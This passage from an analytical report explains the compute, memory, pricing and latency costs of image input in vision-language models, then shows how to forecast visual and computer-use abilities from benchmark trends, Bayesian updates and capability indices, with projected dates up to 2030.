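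In the running example, the first two of the 80 layers would keep every visual token and the other 78 would keep half, so the cache for one image would shrink from 425 to about 218 megabytes. The minute of video would need 13.1 gigabytes instead of 25.5, and the server could handle 13 such users instead of 6.

Osaka and colleagues list several later approaches, which differ in what they save. Some methods from 2025 choose a smaller set of visual tokens before the language model starts, which reduces both prefill work and memory use. Others stop updating visual tokens in selected layers, which reduces computation. A third group compresses or deletes parts of the KV cache. Doing this after prefill frees memory and speeds up decoding but doesn't shorten the wait for the first word.

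How much accuracy a model loses with fewer visual tokens depends on the question. A general description of a beach needs few tokens, while reading a number plate in the background may depend on two or three that a method could easily discard. The model that Wu and colleagues trained with ordinary reinforcement learning lost about 13 points on close inspection when each view was limited to 256 tokens. That limit shrank the whole view rather than removing selected tokens, so a selective method might have lost less.

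#### Discarding the image during the answer

A server could also keep all the visual tokens at first and delete them once the model has extracted the information needed for its answer. In Osaka and colleagues' experiments, blocking the visual tokens hurt performance little after about 64 tokens of a reasoned answer on synthetic pictures, or after 32 when the model counted objects in real photographs. Deleting the image at that point would free 425 megabytes for the rest of a long answer.

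Follow-up questions are difficult because even a long earlier reply may omit the details needed to answer them. A server must therefore either track what the text contains and predict what the user will ask next, or keep a copy of the image and process it again at extra cost.

#### Text as compressed images

DeepSeek-OCR, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in October 2025, uses visual tokens to save memory on text. It renders a document as an image, and a high-compression encoder turns the image into fewer tokens than the text would need. DeepSeek reported that the model could reproduce the text with about 97% precision when the text had fewer than ten times as many tokens as the image. Accuracy fell to about 60% when the text had 20 times as many.

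With tenfold compression, a document of 1,000 text tokens would become 100 visual tokens, and its cache in the running example would shrink from 328 to 33 megabytes. This could suit old parts of a long conversation where only the outline matters, but it is risky for exact details. If 3% of characters were wrong and the errors were independent, a ten-digit account number would be entirely correct only about 74% of the time.

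The saving from rendering text as an image also depends on an encoder designed for it. OpenAI counts a page rendered at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as 1,229 tokens, more than the 1,000 tokens of text it would replace. A developer who rendered text at that size for GPT-6 Astra would pay more and risk misreadings.

### Reusing results and dividing the work

Caching between requests saves money without discarding anything. If two requests begin with the same image, the server can keep the KV cache from the first and skip prefill for the image in the second. Each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so the two inputs must be identical through the end of the image. Putting the image before the question therefore lets several questions about the same image reuse its cache.

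GPT-6 Astra charges $12.50 per million tokens to store input in the cache and $1 to read it back, compared with $10 for ordinary input. Relative to the ordinary price, n questions about the same image cost

$$1.25 + 0.1\,(n-1)$$

instead of n. Caching costs 25% more if nobody asks a second question and saves money as soon as someone does. Five questions about the phone photograph would cost 24 cents for the image instead of 72. With GPT-6.2 Astra, reading from the cache costs only 40 cents per million tokens.

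Caching saves the most money for agents that use a computer. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels counts as 2,448 tokens. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, with a new screenshot at each one, and resends all the earlier screenshots every time. The model would read 5,050 screenshots in total. With GPT-6 Astra, the images alone would cost about $124 without caching and about $15 with it. Deleting old screenshots would save more, but the agent might lose information that they contained.

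#### Separate machines for each stage

Prefill and decoding put different demands on hardware, so they can interfere with each other on a shared machine. On the example server, a user could wait more than nine seconds for the next word of an answer while the GPUs process another user's minute of video. Software can reduce the interruption by splitting the prefill into smaller pieces. A more thorough remedy is to run the vision encoder, prefill and decoding on separate groups of machines, with the number and type chosen for each. Requests without images then skip the encoder.

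The machines have to pass their results to each other, but the amounts are manageable. The encoder's output for the 1,008-pixel image is 1,296 tokens of 8,192 numbers, or about 21 megabytes. After prefill, the server must send the image's full 425-megabyte cache to the decoding machines. Over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes per second, sending the cache takes less than a hundredth of a second for the image and half a second for the minute of video. A slow connection could easily cancel the benefit for video.

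Separating the stages should not reduce accuracy, because the model does the same calculations. As in training, a change in the mix of images and text may leave one group of machines idle while another has a queue. A service with little traffic may do better with shared machines.

### How long users wait

GPT-6 Astra took a median of about three minutes per photograph on Epoch AI's furniture test. At that rate, someone who photographed each of 20 assembly steps would wait about an hour in total. Earlier leading models took roughly six to 30 minutes per photograph, according to IT之家. Epoch AI, quoted by Tom's Guide, still considers slow responses and limited accuracy obstacles to real-time use.

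Reading the photograph probably accounts for very little of this time. The example server reads an image in about a tenth of a second, and a 30-page manual would add only about three seconds. OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's size, so reading could take several times longer, but most of the three minutes must go on reasoning and using tools. Dropping visual tokens would therefore barely shorten the wait, unless it also made each decoding step much faster. Less reasoning would save more time but reduce accuracy somewhat. Skalski describes the same trade-off for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose boxes are unstable on large images. More reasoning improves them but takes longer and costs more.

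The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Laurente-Ticong reports that when Astra directed robotic arms to stand up three bottles using the original control software, an attempt took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost an average of $164.34 in AI processing. The improved software cut this to four minutes and $12.72.

Computer use has become faster for both reasons. OpenAI says that Astra and an update to its Codex agent software complete tasks on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the existing software. Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with a median of about 1.6 hours for skilled people on the full set, but it often leaves a task incomplete.

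Users can also pay to wait less. OpenAI charges twice the standard rate for Astra's fast mode and half for its Batch and Flex services, which suit work that isn't urgent. Reading the phone photograph costs 28.7 cents in fast mode and 7.2 cents through Batch or Flex. An insurer that processes accident photographs overnight can therefore afford much more detail than a company whose assistant has to answer during a conversation.

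### From demonstration to release

Release delays have been much longer for some kinds of input and output than for others. The table lists OpenAI's best-known cases and two more recent ones.

| Ability | First shown | Available to users | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, image input | 14 March 2023 | Paying ChatGPT users, from 25 September 2023 | About 6 months |
| GPT-4o, image input | 13 May 2024 | From the same day | None |
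| GPT-4o, direct speech | 13 May 2024 | A small group from 30 July 2024, paying users generally from 24 September | 2.5 to 4.5 months |
| GPT-4o, image output | 13 May 2024 | From 25 March 2025 | About 10 months |
| o3 and o4-mini, reasoning with image tools | April 2025 | April 2025 | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, including image input | 17 November 2026 | The same day, in ChatGPT and for developers | None |

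OpenAI gave reasons for several of these delays. In March 2023 it said it was working with a single partner, Be My Eyes, which helps blind people, to prepare GPT-4's image input for wider use. When it began the wider release that September, it said a gradual approach would leave time to improve the system and its safeguards. In May 2024 it said GPT-4o's speech and image output still needed work on technical infrastructure, usability and safety. It postponed speech again in June, citing the need to refuse certain content, improve the user experience and prepare to serve millions of people with real-time responses. It did not say how much time each of these took.

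A shortage of GPUs may also have delayed GPT-4's image input, but this is a guess, and the token count alone doesn't make it especially likely. If images took about as many tokens as they later did with GPT-4o, a large photograph would have used as many tokens as about 570 words of text, and users were already sending that much. A GPU shortage is a better explanation for the delay to speech, because a server that has to answer immediately can't wait until it has enough requests to process efficiently.

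The table also doesn't count the time between when a company has an ability and when it first shows it to the public, so a delay of zero doesn't mean the company released the ability as soon as it had it. GPT-4, for example, finished training in August 2022, seven months before OpenAI showed it to the public. If a company stopped giving early demonstrations, its delays in the table would fall to zero without users getting anything sooner.

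New models do not always keep the abilities of earlier ones. GPT-4o could take in speech directly in 2024, but GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model in September 2026, accepts only text and images. Someone who judged progress in speech from that model alone would miss an ability the company had offered for two years.

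## Turning the evidence into a forecast

A forecast about vision needs a specific ability, a threshold for success, a measure and a rate of improvement. The forecaster uses these to estimate a date, adjusts it for constraints that the measure leaves out, adds any release delay, and widens the range in case the trend doesn't continue. The early choices can move the date by years.

### The ability and the bar

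Anyone could check a forecast that a publicly available model will score at least 95% on Epoch AI's 60 furniture photographs by the end of April 2027. That claim is much narrower than "AI will understand furniture assembly", which nobody could check. Xataka points out that the benchmark tests whether a model can inspect a person's work, which is very different from handling the parts and completing the assembly. According to IT之家, Epoch AI considers the skill relevant to repairing cars and household appliances, but a forecaster who cares about repairs needs a separate estimate of how well a high furniture score would predict performance on repairs.

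"Human level" is also a poor threshold unless the forecast gives a score. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent draws floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 interior photographs. Scores run from 0 for random plans to 1 for perfect ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human result. A forecast that models would reach human level on this task would therefore have come true, even though their floor plans are still inaccurate.

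The required success rate can matter even more. In METR's original software data, requiring 80% success instead of the usual 50% cut the best model's time horizon from an hour to about 15 minutes. Epoch AI calculates that requiring 99% would cut it roughly a hundredfold, to under a minute. This is because doubling a task's length roughly halves the odds of success on the fitted curve, and 99% success means odds of 99 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 for 50%.

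METR warned that it had too little good data to estimate horizons at success rates as high as 99%. People don't reach 99% on long tasks either. METR's participants completed only about half of the hour-long tasks, though some failed because they lacked expertise or gave up.

### Choosing a measure

A forecast of an ability should use a measure from the same kind of task. In a calculation cited by Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu found that a time horizon based on chess would have implied that computers of the early 1990s could do tasks lasting hours or days. Similarly, someone forecasting when models will be able to follow parts through a video should start from *Flat-Pack Bench*, where the best model scored 41%, rather than from the 80% on still photographs.

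Equal gains on a measure may also not reflect equal gains in ability. A model that scores 60% on a test is not 50% better at the subject than one that scores 40%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this problem affects every measure of AI capability, including Epoch AI's index. Forecasters still use time horizons because they have often grown at a steady exponential rate, which makes them easy to extrapolate, though that steady growth could end at any time.

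### How far behind computer use is

If horizons in two domains double equally fast, the ratio between them converts directly into a capability lag:

$$\text{lag} = T \times \log_2 R$$

Here T is the doubling time and R is the longer horizon divided by the shorter one. The slower domain needs log₂R doublings to reach the other's current horizon, and each takes T months. The table applies this to the ratios of 40 to 100 that METR found between computer use and the software and reasoning group in 2025.

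| Ratio | Doublings needed | Lag if horizons double every four months | Lag if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.3 | 21 months | 37 months |
| 50 | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

METR put the lag at about two years, which matches the four-month column. The lag depends much more on the doubling time than on the ratio. If the true ratio were twice the estimate, the lag would grow by only one doubling time, but a doubling time twice as long would double the lag.

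The lag is the time computer use needs to reach the *present* level of software, which will itself have moved on by then. With equal growth rates, computer use never catches up. Suppose instead that its horizon doubled every three months and software's every four. Starting from a ratio of 50, computer use would reach software's present level in 17 months, but the two would not be level for

$$\frac{\log_2 50}{\frac{1}{3}-\frac{1}{4}} \approx 68 \text{ months}$$

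METR could not rule out this kind of catching up, so equal growth is an assumption.

The rough estimate from OSWorld 2.0 put the computer-use horizon at about 20 minutes in mid-2026. Reaching 16 hours takes 5.6 doublings, so agents would reach it around April 2028 at the four-month doubling time and September 2029 at the seven-month one. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the horizon to about a quarter, which adds two doublings, or eight to 14 months.

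A later result suggests an earlier date. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of tasks in September, which implies a horizon of about 65 minutes by the same formula. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 16 hours around the end of 2027. But one result from a modified version of the benchmark is not a good reason to abandon the slower estimate.

### Extrapolating the furniture scores

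The best score on Epoch AI's furniture photographs rose from 28% to 80% in about ten months, or 5.2 percentage points a month. At that rate it would pass 100% within four more months, which is impossible. A common solution is to extrapolate the log-odds,

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the share of correct answers. The log-odds are −0.94 at 28% and 1.39 at 80%, a gain of 0.23 a month. A score of 95% corresponds to 2.94, so the remaining 1.56 would take about seven months at the same rate. The best model would then reach 95% in April 2027.

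The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives some reason to expect a straight line in log-odds. Epoch AI models the score of model m on benchmark b as

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores respond to capability, and σ converts log-odds back into a share. If the best model's capability rises steadily, its log-odds rise steadily on every benchmark, fastest where α is high. Extrapolating the furniture scores this way therefore assumes that general capability will keep growing at the same pace and that furniture inspection will keep following it.

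#### Sampling error and the choice of curve

Because GPT-6 Astra was tested on only 60 photographs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%. If it is 88%, the past gain was larger and the remaining gap is smaller, so accuracy should reach 95% in about three months, compared with about 13 months if it is 68%. These estimates assume that the starting 28% is exact and the photographs are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

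Two points are also too few to show what kind of curve the scores follow, because several curves pass exactly through both and give different forecasts. If scores rise by a constant number of percentage points each month, they reach 95% in three months. If their log-odds rise at a constant rate, they take seven months. If the error rate, which fell from 72% to 20% in ten months, falls by the same proportion each month, they take 11 months.

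Older benchmarks can be used to test the log-odds method. On OSWorld, the best score rose from 42.5% in spring 2025 to 72.6% at the end of the year. At the same rate of increase in log-odds, it would have reached about 89% by the beginning of August 2026, and the best system actually scored 90.2%. The close match may be partly luck, because the benchmark changed in between.

The method failed on MMMU, the benchmark of university exam questions. Extrapolating from GPT-4V's 56% in November 2023 and o1's 78.2% ten months later would have given about 92% for August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 84.2%. Progress in log-odds had slowed to about a third of its earlier rate.

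Faulty questions can also limit how high scores go. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points too high, and some respondents had expected the benchmark to saturate quickly because scores were rising steeply. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, though it doubted that faulty questions explained why the best score was only about 80%. A score of 95% on the furniture benchmark requires 57 correct answers out of 60, so four photographs with wrong or ambiguous labels could make it unreachable.

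### Constraints, release delay and surprises

A trend already reflects the constraints that were present while it was measured. Developers raised the furniture score despite imperfect encoders, scarce captions and less efficient training, so lowering the forecast for each of these would count them twice. An adjustment makes sense only for a constraint that is about to change or that the measure doesn't capture.

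The furniture score doesn't measure speed. Someone assembling furniture might want an answer in ten seconds, 18 times faster than Astra's median of three minutes. If speed improves tenfold every ten months, matching Astra's largest gain over earlier leading models, ten-second answers at the same accuracy are about 13 months away. If speed only doubles every ten months, matching Astra's smallest gain, they are about 42 months away. For live help with assembly, speed may well be a bigger obstacle than accuracy.

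The delay a forecast should allow for release also depends on where its data came from. The furniture scores come from models that were already public, so a forecast of the next public model based on them needs no extra delay. A forecast based on a laboratory's private demonstration needs to add the time between demonstration and release, which for OpenAI has ranged from none to about ten months. A product built on the model, such as an assistant that watches through a phone's camera, may need more time for engineering and safety work.

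The last step allows for a break in the trend. If the log-odds trend continues, and sampling error is the only uncertainty, the chance that a model reaches 95% on the furniture photographs within a year of Astra's result is about 94%. If progress slows as it did on MMMU, the chance is only about 11%. If faulty labels cap the score below 95%, it is zero. With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for these cases, the overall chance is

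$$0.6 \times 0.94 + 0.3 \times 0.11 + 0.1 \times 0 \approx 0.60$$

A forecaster could reasonably choose different weights, but a figure near 94% would require almost complete confidence that the trend will hold. Surprises can also speed up progress. For example, GPT-5.6 tripled its predecessor's object-detection score on Roboflow's test.

### Updating on a sudden gain

A sudden gain also bears on why a score was low in the first place. One possibility is a lasting architectural limit, meaning that something in the design of VLMs prevents large improvements however developers train them. Another is that developers had put too little effort into the task. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a limit after a large gain:

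$$P(\text{limit} \mid \text{gain}) = \frac{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{limit})\,P(\text{limit})}{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{limit})\,P(\text{limit}) + P(\text{gain} \mid \text{effort})\,P(\text{effort})}$$

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a forecaster starts out thinking a limit and a lack of effort are equally likely explanations. If there is a limit, a gain as large as the one on furniture has a 5% chance of appearing within ten months, through luck or a loophole in the test, say. If the problem was a lack of effort, the chance is 40%. After the gain, the probability of a limit is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%.

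That conclusion is too strong if the forecaster noticed the benchmark because of its gain. If ten benchmarks were available and only the one with the most dramatic gain made the news, the forecast should use the probability that *at least one* of the ten would show such a gain. If every task had a limit, that probability would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If effort was the problem on every task, it would be 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99%. The probability of a limit therefore falls only from 50% to 29%.

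This correction treats the ten benchmarks as independent, but the same model improvements raise many scores at once. The ten may therefore provide only as much evidence as three or four independent benchmarks. With three, the probability of a limit would be 15%.

By the same numbers, a score that hasn't moved is weaker evidence than a large gain. The chance of seeing no large gain in ten months is 95% if there is a limit and 60% if the problem is a lack of effort, so seeing none raises the probability of a limit from 50% to only 61%. Photo restoration and pathology scores differed little between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Astra, but developers may not have trained for those tasks.

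The two explanations must also be about the same task. The furniture result is good evidence against a limit on comparing a still photograph with a manual, but much weaker evidence about measuring distances or following identical parts through a video.

### Does vision follow general capability?

If visual scores simply follow general capability, a forecaster can predict the general trend and read the visual score from it. Epoch AI publishes curves for doing this, which convert a model's value on its capability index into an expected score on each benchmark. The index can't be used to test whether visual scores do follow general capability, because it gives each model only one capability number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the index's method, deliberately uses the simplest statistical framework possible.

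A model's rank on one kind of task is a fairly good guide to its rank on another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

These correlations probably exaggerate how closely benchmark scores track each other among today's best models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that benchmarks with sparse data over many years give higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2026 model will beat a 2023 model at both mathematics and chart reading even if the two skills are unrelated. Forecasts are usually about the leading models of one period, where differences between skills matter more.

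#### What the general factor leaves unexplained

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. It then compared the size of each component with the size expected from random data of the same shape.

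Epoch AI interprets the one large component as general capability. The second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Epoch AI described the second as a tendency to be good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. The joke in the title refers to Anthropic's Claude models.

The two components are uncorrelated by construction, so a high value on the second means that a model sees worse than its general capability would suggest, not necessarily that it sees badly in absolute terms. Claude Fable 5 loosely fits this description, with strong computer use and weak object detection. But the second component is borderline and mixes agents, vision and mathematics, so it is not evidence of a separate visual ability.

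Other analyses reach different conclusions about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors in language models' scores in 2023, with Ilić, who found one that year. It attributes such conflicts partly to tests that cover too few aspects of intelligence. An analysis with few visual benchmarks could easily miss a visual factor. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* says that computer use could improve enormously with little progress in frontier mathematics.

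Results on individual visual benchmarks suggest a strong general factor, with exceptions. On Blueprint-Bench 2, the newest flagship models rank highest, as general capability would predict. But GPT-5.5 ranks above its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 ranks below Claude Haiku 5.5, which is from Anthropic's smallest model line. Kimi K3's extra lag on furniture is another exception. The general trend is a sensible starting point for a visual forecast, with a margin of at least several months for variation by skill and developer.

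#### Following the trend from far behind

Models' visual ability can track their general capability perfectly and still be far below the human level. In Epoch AI's formula, a visual benchmark may respond to capability as strongly as a mathematics benchmark but have a higher difficulty, D. Scores on both would then rise together and correlate strongly across models, but vision scores would reach any given level later.

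This problem arose in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which put people and models on the same scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single ordering of difficulty suits both, and the paper therefore extends the index to four skill axes. A forecast of when models will match people at a visual task needs a human score on that task, because that score can't be inferred from general capability.

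### Does vision delay general AI?

The answer depends on what counts as general. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, each worth 10 points. Visual processing is one area, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) requires all 100 points. GPT-5 scored 57, including 4 of the 10 points for vision. Vision therefore accounted for 6 of the 43 missing points, while storing long-term memories, where GPT-5 scored zero, accounted for 10.

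Those scores are from 2025, and visual abilities have improved since. The visual area also includes generating images, so a model that only writes text could not get full marks, however well it interprets images.

When a definition requires every ability, the date of AGI is the date of the last one to arrive:

$$t_{\text{AGI}} = \max(t_{\text{vision}},\ t_{\text{memory}},\ t_{\text{reasoning}},\ \dots)$$

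Vision delays AGI only if it is the last required capability to arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that vision has a 90% chance of being ready by 2030 and everything else together has a 50% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 45%, so the visual requirement lowers it by five points. If they tend to arrive together, the effect is smaller. METR similarly argues that the date of automation will probably depend on how quickly AI progresses in the last skills it acquires.

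Vision has a larger role in Metaculus's question on the first general AI system. The system must pass a two-hour test in which judges can send it images and audio as well as text. It must also assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware. The remaining conditions concern exam questions and programming. In a related question on "weakly general" AI, a system must take a school mathematics exam from images of its pages and learn a video game from the screen.

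The leading models can now read exam pages almost routinely, but assembling the model car is far harder. A robot has to tell similar parts apart while they are moving, and it has to place them precisely. Astra was poor at precise placement on RoboDojo. Real hardware can also fail in unexpected ways. Understanding Robots describes a robot that could walk on almost every surface but tripped on a high-friction carpet. If vision delays a "yes" on the Metaculus question, the assembly condition is the most likely reason, though control and hardware could take longer to solve than vision.

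A definition based on office work makes vision less important. When one of Epoch AI's researchers listed emails he had received and asked why AI hadn't handled them, he found no visual obstacles, only ones such as his schedule, his preferences and earlier conversations. Hong tested six models on real work at Epoch AI in late 2026, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the general index. But much other work depends on vision, including design, laboratory work and using software with no text interface.

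### Forecasts as of November 2026

In July 2025, METR published one of the few general forecasts that cover visual computer use. It suggested that even domains where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes might reach time horizons of days to weeks within five years. From a 20-minute horizon in mid-2026, agents would reach 40 hours, a working week, around October 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or around June 2030 if it doubles every seven. Both dates fall within METR's five years, which end in July 2030.

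The table lists the dates from these calculations. For the furniture score, the slower case assumes the same slowdown as on MMMU. For speed, the faster case assumes a tenfold improvement every ten months and the slower case a twofold one.

| Event | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| A model scores 95% on the furniture photographs | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| A model matches Astra's 80% in ten seconds per photograph | October 2027 | Early 2030 |
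| Agents complete half of computer tasks that take people 16 hours | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Agents complete 80% of such tasks | December 2028 | November 2030 |
| Agents complete half of computer tasks that take people 40 hours | October 2028 | June 2030 |

Progress could take longer than the slower dates suggest. The furniture score may never reach 95% if some labels are wrong, and the computer-use estimates extrapolate to tasks much longer than the ones they are based on.

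Results on OSWorld 2.0 could show fairly soon which pace is closer. The best agent should fully complete about 61% of the original 108 tasks by June 2027 if the doubling time is four months, or about 42% if it is seven. The usual margin of error with that many tasks is about nine points either way, so one official result near either figure would be useful evidence. If a run under the original rules confirmed Fable 5.1's score before then, the seven-month pace would already look too slow.
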